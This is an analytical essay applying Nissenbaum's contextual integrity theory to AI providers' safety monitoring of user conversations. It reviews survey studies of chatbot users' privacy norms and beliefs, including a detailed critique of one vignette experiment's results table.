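# Contextual integrity and the safety monitoring of AI conversations

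## What contextual integrity says and how AI conversations are monitored

Contextual integrity is the theory that a transfer of personal information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information, and respects privacy otherwise. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the idea in a 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and developed it further in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. Researchers have since used it to study search engines, fitness trackers, smart-home devices and chatbots.

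With chatbots, the transfers include safety monitoring. The company that runs an AI model (the provider) holds its users' conversations and automatically scans them for signs of danger or misuse. Staff read some of the flagged conversations, and the provider sometimes alerts a parent, a crisis service or the police. Nissenbaum rejects the reasoning behind two quick verdicts on this monitoring: that reading a private conversation always violates privacy, and that nothing can violate privacy once the user has accepted the terms of service.

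### Five elements of a flow

Nissenbaum's 2004 article began with a puzzle about surveillance in public places. The usual theories could not easily explain why filming a person on the street would be objectionable if anybody could have seen that person there. Nissenbaum answered that every area of life has norms about information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that the article separated norms of appropriateness, about what is fitting to reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, about where the information may go next. For example, it is appropriate for a patient in a clinic to describe a physical complaint, but not a salary.

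In later work one kind of norm does both jobs. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, writes it in terms of an information flow, meaning one transfer of information, with five elements:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the information subject, the person it is about, who need not be the sender
- the information type, such as symptoms, school grades or salary
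- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty

When a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, the patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information type is a health condition, and the patient shares it in confidence. If the patient told their employer instead and the other four elements stayed the same, the norms that made the first flow ordinary would not cover the new one. More likely, the employer would hear from the clinic, which would then be the sender and would have broken the patient's confidence. But few people would object if the patient asked the doctor to certify to the employer that the patient was fit for work, because the patient would have consented and the employer would receive only a yes or no.

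The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) suggests finding it by completing the sentence "This information flow is fine if". Wearers of fitness trackers completed it in many ways: if my doctor needs it, if I choose to share it, if nobody puts it in a file. Consent is one of many such conditions. A search warrant is another, since it makes the flow depend on a judge's approval. This is why, for Nissenbaum, accepting the terms of service does not settle whether a flow is appropriate. A rule of notice and consent approves any practice that the company announced and the user agreed to.

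She is equally firm that privacy is not secrecy. If a flow of information that security requires is also appropriate, no privacy is lost. People who speak of trading privacy for security usually assume instead that privacy means stopping information from moving. A safety scan therefore does not by definition reduce privacy, and its defenders and critics both have to argue whether the flow it creates is appropriate.

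Leaving out one element of an information flow can hide a change in it. Defenders of cameras in public places point out that any passer-by could see the same people. Nissenbaum replies that people can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever watches the camera feed, so a reciprocal flow has become one-way. A parallel defence of scanning AI conversations would be that the provider already has the text, which is true but leaves out that the user sent it to get a reply.

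The theory has not settled how to treat cases like that example. When a provider scans a conversation on its own servers, the data need not leave the company. The scan changes how the data is used, but use is not one of the five elements. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add it because American health and finance privacy rules so often depend on it, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Kumar and colleagues treat purpose as part of the setting. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI companies' reports to the police, includes purpose in the transmission principle. That is the most convenient approach for analyzing monitoring, because a scan inside the company then counts as a new flow.

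### The decision heuristic

Nissenbaum's 2010 book sets out a nine-step procedure, which she calls a decision heuristic, for judging a new practice. Kumar and colleagues work through the procedure using interviews with 54 people about Fitbit, a wearable device that records steps, heart rate and sleep. The nine steps fall into four stages.

1. **Describe the new flow.** The analyst names the practice, the social setting it belongs to, and the five elements. Here a device sends detailed body data about its wearer to doctors or health insurers, automatically and continuously.
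2. **Compare it with entrenched norms.** Patients already tell doctors about their exercise and sleep, but they choose to do so, and they do it when the doctor needs to know.
3. **Treat a departure as a presumptive violation.** Automatic transmission takes away the patient's choice and the chance to explain the numbers. (One wearer's device recorded dozens of flights of stairs during a hurricane, because the air pressure kept changing.)
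4. **Ask whether the new flow nevertheless does better, and recommend.** Kumar and colleagues conclude that the data should not flow automatically to insurers, and that patients should decide whether to bring it to their doctors.

Most of the argument happens in the fourth stage. The analyst looks first at interests, meaning who gains and who loses, and then at moral and political values such as autonomy, fairness and the distribution of power. In the Fitbit case, the worry was that insurers would charge more to people who could least afford it. The analyst then considers the purposes of the setting itself, which Nissenbaum finds missing from most privacy debates. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment and discrimination, but it also helps medicine serve its purpose. Patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and that of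 people around them.

The same reasoning can justify sharing information against a person's wishes. Doctors report some diagnoses to public health officials whether or not the patient likes it, and Nissenbaum accepts this because containing disease is one of the purposes of health care. Kumar and colleagues consider a case closer to chatbot monitoring, in which Fitbit looks for signs of an irregular heartbeat and tells the wearer to contact a doctor if it finds them. They write that the company could be justified in sending the data directly to a doctor if the danger were extraordinary enough, but they doubt that an irregular heartbeat qualifies. They also note that when Apple and Google cited privacy in resisting work with health agencies on tracking the coronavirus, Nissenbaum called the argument a "flamboyant smokescreen".

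So a flow that nobody expected can pass the test, because contextual integrity does more than record expectations. This limits what a survey can prove. Evidence that users did not expect their conversations to reach the police takes an analyst only through the third stage. If the provider, or whoever speaks for it, then argues that the flow prevents harm, they have to show that it does and how much it harms the people it exposes.

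### Chatbots have few entrenched norms

The second stage compares the new flow with existing norms, but there are few for chatbots. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's reference guide to the theory, gives three possible results: the flow conforms to a norm, it breaches one, or no norm covers it. The guide calls the last case a lacuna, which requires full evaluation just as a breach does.

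One difficulty is that a single chatbot serves many purposes. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that developers used to build a system for one application, which fixed the context in advance, whereas people now ask the same chatbot about grammar, illness and legal trouble. They read 31 papers on protecting what users type and found that over three-quarters proposed a single framework for every use. All eleven publicly available tools they examined also applied one framework to every use.

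The norms also seem least developed for monitoring, which the company behind an AI assistant carries out. In the interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), participants had detailed views on what an assistant should do with what they told it. Their views on the company were sparser and closer to general attitudes towards institutions.

An analyst can get a baseline, the set of norms against which to compare a new flow, in roughly three ways.

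One way to identify norms is to ask users. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 300 people rate data-sharing scenarios. The risk is that researchers mistake preferences for norms. Kumar and colleagues argue that a well-designed survey should even out individual differences and reveal the shared norm, except in scenarios so new that no norm exists. Much of chatbot monitoring may involve such scenarios.

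Another way is to borrow the rules of a similar, older setting. Nissenbaum once compared web search to consulting a library, where readers expect staff to keep quiet about what they look up. The legal scholar Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), points out that Google would be unlikely to agree. It could describe the same people as customers, or as the product it offers to advertisers, and the advertisers would describe them differently again. The choice of analogy can decide the verdict before anyone has examined the flow of information. A chatbot conversation resembles counselling in some ways and a letter or a website post in others, and each has very different rules for passing information on.

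Cheon and colleagues take the remaining option and choose a baseline on ethical grounds. Under it, a provider uses conversations only to produce responses, and any other use or outside transfer needs a justification. They defend this baseline on the grounds that people confide in chatbots and that the companies have far more information and power than their users. They also say plainly that it is a normative choice and that they did not observe it among users. This candour is welcome, but the baseline determines who bears the burden of proof, and someone who started from a duty to prevent serious violence would instead ask a provider to justify not reporting a conversation.

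None of the three is reliable on its own. A verdict that holds under all three deserves some confidence, and where the verdicts differ, it helps to know that the dispute is about the starting point. Nissenbaum now thinks the comparison can be skipped. She wrote in 2019 that so many practices lack a clear precedent that an analyst may map the flow and go straight to interests, values and purposes. That helps less with chatbots than with clinics, because everyone knows roughly what a clinic is for, but the purpose of a conversation with a general assistant depends on what the user came to do.

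### Objections to the theory, and to its use

Critics have long suspected that a theory built on entrenched norms favours existing practices. Nissenbaum partly agrees, writing that a theory that always resisted new information flows would be far too conservative because many of them are highly beneficial. Her theory gives existing norms only the benefit of the doubt, because she sees them as a "settled accommodation" among competing interests. She answers the objection that norms often favour the powerful by arguing that the evaluation in the theory's later steps is as likely as any method to expose a bad convention.

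Diamantis makes a related argument by imagining a neutral judge who applies the theory in a lawsuit between a data company and one of its customers. The judge must weigh values such as autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth, with no ranking to go by. Diamantis predicts that over many cases the richer and more persistent party wins. A company that loses can modify the practice and try again. Once a version survives in court, it becomes a normal part of social life, and the theory's presumption in favor of entrenched norms begins to protect it.

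Nissenbaum's reply does not fully answer this argument, because Diamantis doubts the evaluative steps themselves. He thinks conscientious people could follow them and still disagree. But he is criticizing a rule for courts, and he concedes that every other theory of privacy may be worse. An analyst outside court can at least say which value decided the verdict. Diamantis's worry about time is harder to dismiss. Once a provider has scanned conversations for years, it can argue that everybody expects scanning, and a survey of users would partly measure expectations that the provider's own practice created.

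Another criticism concerns how researchers apply the theory to AI. In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) checked nine studies of language models against four tenets drawn from Nissenbaum. Seven of the nine specified all five elements of a flow. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow; the others relied on older ideas, such as keeping sensitive data from leaking or sharing as little as possible. All nine used laws, general directives, data categories or people's stated preferences in place of norms, and none mentioned the decision heuristic.

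Laws and preferences are poor substitutes. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy, and the rule that doctors report certain diseases may be right even if patients dislike it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think the nine studies are useful for checking compliance or gauging preferences, but they object to presenting the results as findings about privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

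Much of this literature is also about what a model reveals while it does a task for someone, whereas monitoring concerns what the provider does with the conversation afterwards. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* is typical. In its example, an assistant that books a medical appointment should pass on the relevant history and leave out unneeded insurance details. On a standard test, one of the company's tools cut such leaks from about 33% to 8% for the model GPT-4o.

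### The chain of monitoring

Monitoring is a series of flows, each of which makes the next one possible. Adam Barth and colleagues gave such onward flows a place in the theory in 2006, when they put it into formal logic. They expressed norms from legislation in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what must happen before or after what, and, as Cheon and colleagues note, they covered both a recipient's passing information on and duties to notify someone after a disclosure. In that style, a rule for reports to the police might be:

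$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{report} \rightarrow (\mathbf{P}\,\text{review} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{notify})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", $\mathbf{P}$ means "at some earlier time" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some later time". The rule requires that whenever the provider reports a conversation, a person has already reviewed it and the provider later tells the user. A computer can check a log of transfers against a rule like this, but it can't check whether the rule is a good one, because the norm is an input to Barth's framework, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts it.

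Cheon and colleagues divide reporting to the police into five stages. Their scheme fits safety monitoring in general if the fourth stage allows recipients other than the police.

| Link | Sender → recipient | Purpose or condition | What is new since the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | User → AI model, run by the provider | To produce a reply | Nothing; this is the starting point |
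| Detection | Provider → automated scanner | To find danger or misuse | The purpose, and a flag on the text |
| Human review | Provider → employee or contractor | To decide, under internal criteria, whether to act | A person reads the text |
| Disclosure | Provider → parent, chosen contact, crisis service or police | The provider's own criteria, within the law | The information leaves the company, perhaps with account details |
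| Later use | Recipient → others, such as prosecutors and courts | The recipient's own purposes | Prevention may give way to punishment |

Disclosure takes two main forms. An alert goes to a parent, a contact the user chose, or a crisis service, and mostly leads to care. A referral goes to the police or another authority that did not ask for it, and can turn a conversation into evidence. A chain can also stop early, for instance when a reviewer decides a flagged conversation is harmless.

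Cheon and colleagues compare every link with the original conversation rather than with the previous link. Each link may seem only a small change from the last, and a provider could defend them one at a time while the text moves from a private exchange to a courtroom. They also judge each link separately. A good reason to tell the police about a threat does not by itself justify using the same conversation to punish the person who wrote it.

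Suppose a user writes to a chatbot about wanting to hurt his brother, and the scanner flags the conversation. Written out in full, the human review that follows is this flow:

- **Sender:** the provider
- **Recipient:** a reviewer who works for the provider or its contractor
- **Information subject:** the user, and also the brother
- **Information type:** the user's thoughts and feelings, now with a label that marks them as dangerous
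- **Transmission principle:** the provider's internal criteria, applied in order to decide whether to act

In the original conversation, the user sent the text to the model on the condition that it would be used to produce a reply. The sender, recipient and condition have all changed, and the text now has a label. Under the baseline that Cheon and colleagues chose, the review therefore needs a justification. They consider review that prevents abuse justified if the provider discloses its scope and standards. The subjects are still the same two people. One of them may never have used the chatbot or agreed to anything, and he is also the person the review might protect.

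## A survey experiment with 300 ChatGPT users

Tran and colleagues studied users' norms with a factorial vignette survey, in which people rate short scenarios whose details vary at random. Most people would probably say yes if a researcher asked them outright whether they care who sees their data. If they instead rate dozens of scenarios, each naming a recipient among other details, the researcher can compare the average ratings for different recipients. Because the details are combined at random, a difference in these averages comes from the recipient rather than the other details.

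The method suits contextual integrity because the theory already divides an information flow into parts that a researcher can vary. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) had 569 people rate scenarios that differed in who received information and how the recipient used it. Both factors strongly affected whether sharing sensitive information met people's expectations. Martin and Nissenbaum criticized older polls that ask how sensitive a type of information is without specifying a recipient or a use, which makes the answers ambiguous. Even respondents whom a standard classification calls "unconcerned" about privacy rated the scenarios, on average, as falling short of their expectations.

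Researchers later used vignettes to ask 350 American Facebook users about research on their posts. Whether users knew of the research mattered most, but the researchers' field, the content and the purpose also had effects. Tran and colleagues modelled their survey on that one, and they too expected the recipient to matter, but they did not detect such an effect.

### How the survey worked

Tran and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States through an online panel and paid them $4 each. Their average age was 36, and the sample had higher shares of men, Democrats and college graduates than the country as a whole. Participants were supposed to use ChatGPT at least monthly, but 15.5% then reported using it less often. Because nobody under 18 took part, the results can't show what teenagers think of alerts to their parents.

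Each participant read 30 vignettes about the sharing of their own ChatGPT conversations. Software filled in seven details at random:

- **Recipient:** a hospital, an insurance company, a big tech company, a charitable foundation, a government agency, or a university researcher in either computer science or social science
- **Location of the recipient:** the United States, the European Union or China
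- **Purpose:** one of eight, including improving the user experience, training AI models, personalizing advertising, assessing mental health and fighting terrorism
- **Content:** all conversations, or only those about work, social life, health, or legal and ethical guidance
- **Notice or consent:** someone asked the user for consent in advance, informed the user, or did neither
- **Anonymisation:** yes or no
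- **Identifying details:** removed or left in

In one possible vignette, paraphrased here, an insurance company in the European Union has received your ChatGPT conversations about your health and wants to use them to predict human behaviour. Nobody informed you. Someone anonymised the conversations first but left in the details that identify you.

Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate two statements about each vignette: that this was an appropriate use of their ChatGPT data, and that it would concern them. That gave 9,000 judgments, each with two ratings. Tran and colleagues analysed each rating with a linear mixed model, which estimates the effect of every detail at once:

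$$y_{ij} = \mu + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ijk} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of vignette $j$, and $x_{ijk}$ is 1 if the vignette contains detail $k$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\mu$ is the expected rating of a reference vignette, in which an American hospital gets all of the user's conversations to improve the user experience with AI, the user has been asked for consent, and the conversations are anonymised and contain no identifying details. Each $\beta_k$ is the number of points by which detail $k$ raises or lowers the rating relative to that reference. The term $u_i$ accounts for person $i$'s general tendency to give high or low ratings, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

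### How sensitive users consider their chats

In another part of the survey, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, though only 22% chose "highly sensitive". On average, participants rated their agreement that such conversations would stay private at 40, on a scale where 50 is neutral. Even so, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% had discussed their finances, and about 27% had sought mental health support from it.

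Tran and colleagues describe this as a disconnect between concern and behaviour. If Martin and Nissenbaum are right, much of it may not be a contradiction. Someone can describe a symptom to ChatGPT to get an answer and still consistently object to an insurer reading the exchange, because that is a different flow of information, with a different recipient and purpose. The average of 40 is harder to explain this way, since it suggests that many people doubt their chats will stay private but write them anyway.

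Participants also sorted 14 kinds of personal information by sensitivity. They rated chats as more sensitive than the contents of emails, less sensitive than phone calls or text messages, and about as sensitive as a record of websites visited. The email result is odd, because only 7% of participants rated the contents of their emails as highly sensitive, compared with 57% for who their friends are and what they like. Somebody may have swapped two labels in the chart, in which case email would rank above chats. This is easy to check because the data are public, but until someone does, the comparison with phone calls is safer to rely on than the one with email.

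### Which details changed the ratings

Participants disapproved of most of the sharing. Across all vignettes, the average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Tran and colleagues found statistically significant effects for only three of the seven factors: notice or consent, anonymisation, and the removal of identifying details. The table shows these effects and some of the others, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

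| Change from the reference vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User informed, rather than asked for consent | −0.37 (0.71) | +0.23 (0.71) |
| User not informed | −4.15 (0.76) | +2.42 (0.73) |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 (0.58) | +1.12 (0.58) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 (0.59) | +2.33 (0.58) |
| Government agency, rather than hospital | −0.23 (1.09) | +0.69 (1.16) |
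| Fighting terrorism, rather than improving user experience | −1.41 (1.11) | +0.50 (1.12) |
| Chats about social life, rather than all chats | −1.50 (0.82) | +1.31 (0.88) |

The reference vignette, which has every safeguard, has an expected appropriateness rating of 41.38. Without notice, anonymisation or the removal of identifying details, it falls to

$$41.38 - 4.15 - 1.36 - 2.03 = 33.84$$

Together, the three safeguards raise the expected rating by about 7.5 points, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings. Even with all three, the rating is still well below the neutral 50, so the average participant still objects. Adding the best-rated recipient, purpose and content raises the expected rating to only about 44.5, and none of the differences in recipient, purpose or content is distinguishable from chance.

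Asking participants for consent made little difference compared with only informing them. One reason may be that the wording mentions a request for consent but not that the participant gave it. The large drop comes when nobody informs the user at all. These results fit Nissenbaum's view that consent is only one of many conditions on a flow, but they don't show that consent is worthless, because no vignette described a person who had clearly agreed or refused.

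Participants also differed a great deal from one another. An appendix to the preprint shows that each additional point of agreement that online companies collect too much information was associated with a drop of roughly 0.3 points in appropriateness. Two participants a standard deviation apart on that question would differ by six or seven points in their ratings, nearly as much as the combined effect of all three safeguards. Worried people gave lower ratings throughout, but Tran and colleagues found no sign that a lack of notice bothered them more than it bothered others.

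General attitudes are still a poor guide to what a given person will accept. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, asked nine language models to predict people's answers to this survey and four others from each person's background, experience with AI and stated attitudes. The best model matched people's answers only 40.4% of the time. On Tran and colleagues' scale, a prediction within 15 points counted as a match. Predictions based on stated attitudes alone were often less accurate than those based on experience with AI. A provider therefore can't rely on a general privacy poll, or on a model's predictions, to learn how its users would judge a particular disclosure.

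### Errors in the table of results

The published table of results contains several apparent misprints, which also appear in the preprint. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error. For users who were informed, that gives −0.52, but the table has −5.42. The p-value of 0.60 in the same row fits −0.52, so being informed was statistically indistinguishable from being asked. For anonymisation, the table gives a p-value below 0.001 beside a t-value of −2.36, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The effect of anonymisation on appropriateness therefore passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but by a much smaller margin than the printed p-value indicates. In the concern model, the effect narrowly misses that threshold. The text also omits anonymisation from its list of what affected appropriateness, although the table and the abstract include it.

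A more serious problem is that the location rows for China and the European Union in the appropriateness model repeat, digit for digit, the rows for a big tech company and a university computer scientist. This is probably a copying mistake, because the standard errors are the size one would expect for a factor with seven options, not three.

The average ratings support this. If every detail appears equally often, the model's reference rating plus the average effect of each factor should equal the average of all ratings. For concern, the sum is 67.3, which matches the average that Tran and colleagues report. For appropriateness, the sum is 38.8, but they report 37.6. If the other entries are right, the correct location effects must add up to about −1.4. Participants would then have rated sharing with recipients in China and the European Union as slightly less appropriate than sharing with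 American recipients, by an average of 0.7 points, which is the direction Tran and colleagues had predicted.

They write that location had no significant effect, which may be correct. But among their limitations they mention marginal effects for content and location, and no location entry in the table is close to marginal. The absence of a location effect on appropriateness is therefore unconfirmed until someone publishes the correct numbers or reruns the model. The entries for recipient, purpose and content show no such signs of error.

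### Why the recipient seemed not to matter

Under contextual integrity, a change of recipient creates a new information flow, and the earlier surveys found that recipients mattered. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may see sharing chatbot data as a problem regardless of who receives it or why. They also acknowledge that their vignettes may have missed the distinctions users care about. Several features of the design support the second explanation.

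"Only the safeguards matter" is too strong a summary of Tran and colleagues' results. Leaving conversations unanonymised lowered appropriateness by 1.36 points, which was statistically significant. The purpose of fighting terrorism lowered it by 1.41 points, which was not. The second estimate is much less certain because each purpose appeared in only an eighth of the vignettes, whereas half the vignettes were anonymised. In the Facebook survey, differences between research fields of 1.5 to 1.9 points were significant because that survey had more judgments for each field. Tran and colleagues could easily have missed effects of that size.

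The gap between an insurance company and a hospital was 0.32 points, and the uncertainty around it allows for a difference of two or three points at most. Contextual integrity holds that the move from clinic to insurer changes the whole character of a flow, so a gap this small is surprising, and low precision doesn't fully explain it.

A better explanation is that the analysis looked at each detail separately, while the theory is about combinations of details. People may approve when a hospital assesses their mental health and disapprove when it personalizes advertising. The model averages these cases with others, such as a hospital fighting terrorism, so hospitals and insurance companies could have the same average even if participants distinguished sharply between purposes for each. Seven recipients and eight purposes make 56 pairs with about 160 judgments each, enough to detect a large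 effect in a pair chosen in advance. Tran and colleagues didn't test these pairs, and they note that isolating more complex flows would have raised the risk of false positives.

Participants may also have skimmed. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues required at least five seconds on each vignette. To their surprise, the survey took notably longer and participants liked it less, so they dropped the requirement. The longer survey time suggests that many people had been spending less than five seconds on a text with seven varying details. Every vignette also had the same order. The recipient, location and purpose came in the opening sentence, and the three safeguards came in short sentences at the end, just before the rating. The safeguards were the details that had an effect, and a hurried reader would have seen them last.

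Two of the safeguards also overlap. A quarter of the vignettes, including the one paraphrased above, described conversations that were anonymised but still contained identifying details. It isn't clear what that would mean in practice. Both safeguards concern whether anyone can tell who wrote the conversation, so participants may have split that one concern between the two.

In another part of the same survey, Tran and colleagues asked how willing people were to have their chat history used for different purposes. The average was 62.9 for giving chatbots access to it in return for more personalized answers, 47.7 for improving search results, 32.6 for improving content moderation on the participant's social media, and 26.6 for making the participant's posts more popular. (The table lists the average for search results as significantly different from neutral, but with a t-value of −1.2 it is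 not.) Average willingness thus varied by 36 points depending on where the same data went and how it was used. These questions measured willingness, not appropriateness, and Tran and colleagues added them after registering their plan, so the comparison with the vignettes is loose. Still, the answers are the survey's most telling evidence that users care where their conversations go.

The conclusion also depends on how one classifies the details. Tran and colleagues conclude that only the transmission principle affected judgments, because they count purpose separately. Cheon and colleagues include purpose in the transmission principle, so under their scheme the same data would show that some parts of the principle affected judgments but purpose did not.

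The null results are weak evidence against contextual integrity, but they do suggest that people have no strong general ranking of who may receive their chats. This is to be expected if norms for chatbots have not yet settled.

### What the survey can tell us about safety monitoring

None of the vignettes described safety monitoring. They included no imminent danger, no review by the provider's own safety staff and no report to the police. Some readers might take "a big tech company" to mean the provider, but the vignettes present it as a recipient of the conversations and don't identify who shared them.

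The closest case to safety monitoring is a government agency that receives conversations to fight terrorism. If the effects add up, its expected appropriateness without any of the three safeguards is about 32, compared with 34 for a hospital that wants to improve the user experience. This small gap doesn't show that people see little difference between counter-terrorism and product improvement, because only about 160 of the 9,000 judgments paired a government agency with counter-terrorism, and fewer than half of the participants would have seen that pairing. The vignette also describes an agency collecting an ordinary user's chats, with no reason to think they contain anything dangerous, so it is a poor model for a provider that reports one user after finding an apparent threat.

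The results on safeguards carry over better, but not to every kind of monitoring. A provider can anonymise conversations and remove identifying details when it studies them in bulk. An alert or a police referral has to identify someone, or nobody can act on it, so the only safeguard left is to notify the user. In the model, the expected rating for a flow in which the user is identifiable is about 37.6 with notice and 33.8 without. If these numbers apply at all, telling users would help a little but leave most of the objection in place.

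In their argument about police reports, Cheon and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that acceptance of disclosure to third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and de-identification. The conditions did raise acceptance, but "depends" may suggest that meeting them makes a disclosure acceptable, and the average rating with every condition met was 41. The survey better supports their other claim, that users regard their chats as sensitive.

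Informing people did about as well as asking them, but this does not show that a paragraph in a privacy policy is enough, as a company might argue. The vignettes stipulated that the participant had been informed that their data was collected. Somebody who clicked through the terms of service may not know that the company scans conversations or that staff may read them, and may be closer to the participants whom nobody told. The survey also did not distinguish between a general warning in advance, a message about a particular disclosure, and a message sent afterwards.

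A survey of safety monitoring would have to vary other factors: how serious and imminent the danger is, whether a person has checked the automated flag, whether the recipient is a relative, a crisis service or the police, and how often such flags turn out to be wrong. It would also need participants to judge from more than one position. Tran and colleagues' participants rated uses of "my ChatGPT data", so they always judged as the user whose conversation was being used. If a man tells a chatbot he wants to hurt his brother, their answers give some indication of how the man would feel about disclosure, but they were not asked to answer as the brother.

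## What users think happens to their chats, and how monitoring changes what they write

The vignette ratings show what users consider appropriate, but not what they think already happens to their chats or what they type once they have formed a view about it. Debates about monitoring often confuse the three. Expecting AI companies to monitor chats is different from permitting it, yet some people argue that nobody can object because everybody expects it. Others infer an opinion from behaviour, arguing that people who confide in a chatbot can't care much about privacy, whatever they tell a pollster.

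### What users believe about storage and access

Many regular users don't know what a company may do with their inputs. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in the summer of 2024 and surveyed those who used a chatbot at least weekly. The screening sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They kept 906 participants after dropping people who rushed or failed a quality check. Of these, 53.8% did not know whether the company used their inputs to improve its models, 35.8% knew that it could, and 10.5% believed that it did not. Most (76.5%) were unsure whether they could opt out, and only 14.1% knew that they could.

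Grosse and Ebert's question closest to safety monitoring was about who can see what participants share with their chatbots. The options were the participant alone, employees of the chatbot's parent company, other users, potentially everyone on the internet, or "I don't know". The paper includes this question in its appendix but doesn't report the answers, which would have shown how many participants realise that staff may read their chats.

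A survey in the United States two years later had similar results. The search company DuckDuckGo polled 1,944 adults in June 2026, and CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that 53% did not know or were unsure whether companies may train AI on conversations. Only 25% knew that courts or the police could subpoena chatbot records. DuckDuckGo sells a rival chat service and benefits from such findings, but its figure on training is close to the British one.

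*It's a Fair Game* (2024), by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues, draws on histories of ChatGPT conversations and interviews with 19 chatbot users. According to the summary in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), users constantly weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience. Some accepted the risk, some removed details by hand, and some gave up on the task. But users had mistaken ideas of how a chatbot processes what they type, so even a careful user could misjudge the risk.

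Users may also think of different recipients at different moments. In hour-long interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, 12 disabled American adults applied two opposite sets of norms to the same disclosure, one for the assistant, which doesn't judge them, and one for the company that holds the data. They told a chatbot more or less than they would tell a person depending on which recipient they had in mind. Someone who is thinking about the assistant may not ask who else can read the conversation.

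Chatbot memory makes it even harder for users to predict where their information will reappear. A diagnosis that a user mentions while asking about medication can come up again when they are planning dinner. The interviewees liked not having to repeat themselves, but they disliked seeing the information turn up where it didn't belong. The same paper cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, 35% of whom had health information in memory. The system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user, so people can hardly keep track of what it stores.

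Some users realize they know little about what happens to their chats. About half the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted to know who could access their information and conversations. One participant also wanted an independent check that companies delete chats when they promise to.

### Expecting to be watched is not agreeing to it

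Continued use is weak evidence that users accept what a provider does with their chats, even when they know about it, because they may not know they can refuse. In Grosse and Ebert's sample, 324 people knew that chats could be used for training, and 128 knew they could opt out. At least 196 of the 324, or 60%, therefore did not know they could opt out. They could have stopped using chatbots, but that is a different choice from keeping the chatbot and withholding the data. A user who dislikes safety scanning may have no setting to change at all.

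People who expect little privacy tend to object to the lack of it. In the DuckDuckGo survey, 39% of respondents did not trust large AI companies at all to protect their data, and 14% mostly or completely trusted them. After the pollsters explained how companies may handle chatbot data, 58% were uncomfortable with companies training AI on conversations. People with low expectations of privacy are predicting how a company will behave, and they can approve of that behavior, be resigned to it or be angry about it.

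People can also approve of a practice without predicting that it happens. In *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, almost all the patients interviewed "expected human intervention to be absolutely necessary" if somebody using a therapy app mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming others. Here "expected" means that they thought it ought to happen, not that they were predicting what an existing app does. A general chatbot is not a therapy app, but their answer is better evidence about norms than a prediction would be.

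Users' expectations of privacy are also easy to shift. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress and sleep. Half of them, chosen at random, read that it would collect little personal information and protect what it collected. They rated its privacy protection 0.91 standard deviations higher than the others did, a large effect given that they couldn't check the promise. A blunt warning might well lower expectations in the same way. If low expectations counted as consent, a provider could obtain consent just by announcing that it monitors everyone.

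### What people type

Many people tell chatbots secrets. YouGov found that 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret that they had told nobody else. DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, the company's report on its own poll, found that a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they had never told a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child. The two figures are compatible, because DuckDuckGo counted only people who use AI, and some of them may have told someone not on that list. In DuckDuckGo's poll, the share was 43% among AI users with children at home and 25% among the rest.

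People's behaviour sometimes matches their stated concerns. Tran and colleagues' participants were unwilling to let a chatbot read their emails, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. In Grosse and Ebert's British sample, only about 6% had connected a chatbot to their email, although some may not have had the option. People often refuse to give a product a new kind of access, but they are less guarded about what they type into an ordinary message.

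Many users still take some care with what they share. Of Grosse and Ebert's participants, 37% said they never used a chatbot with sensitive information in their free time. Another 37% said they edited their inputs for privacy at least occasionally, and about 26% said they never edited them. People were more careful at work, where 19% never edited their inputs. These figures probably overstate users' caution because, as Grosse and Ebert point out, someone who asks what to do about their depression may not notice that they have shared anything sensitive.

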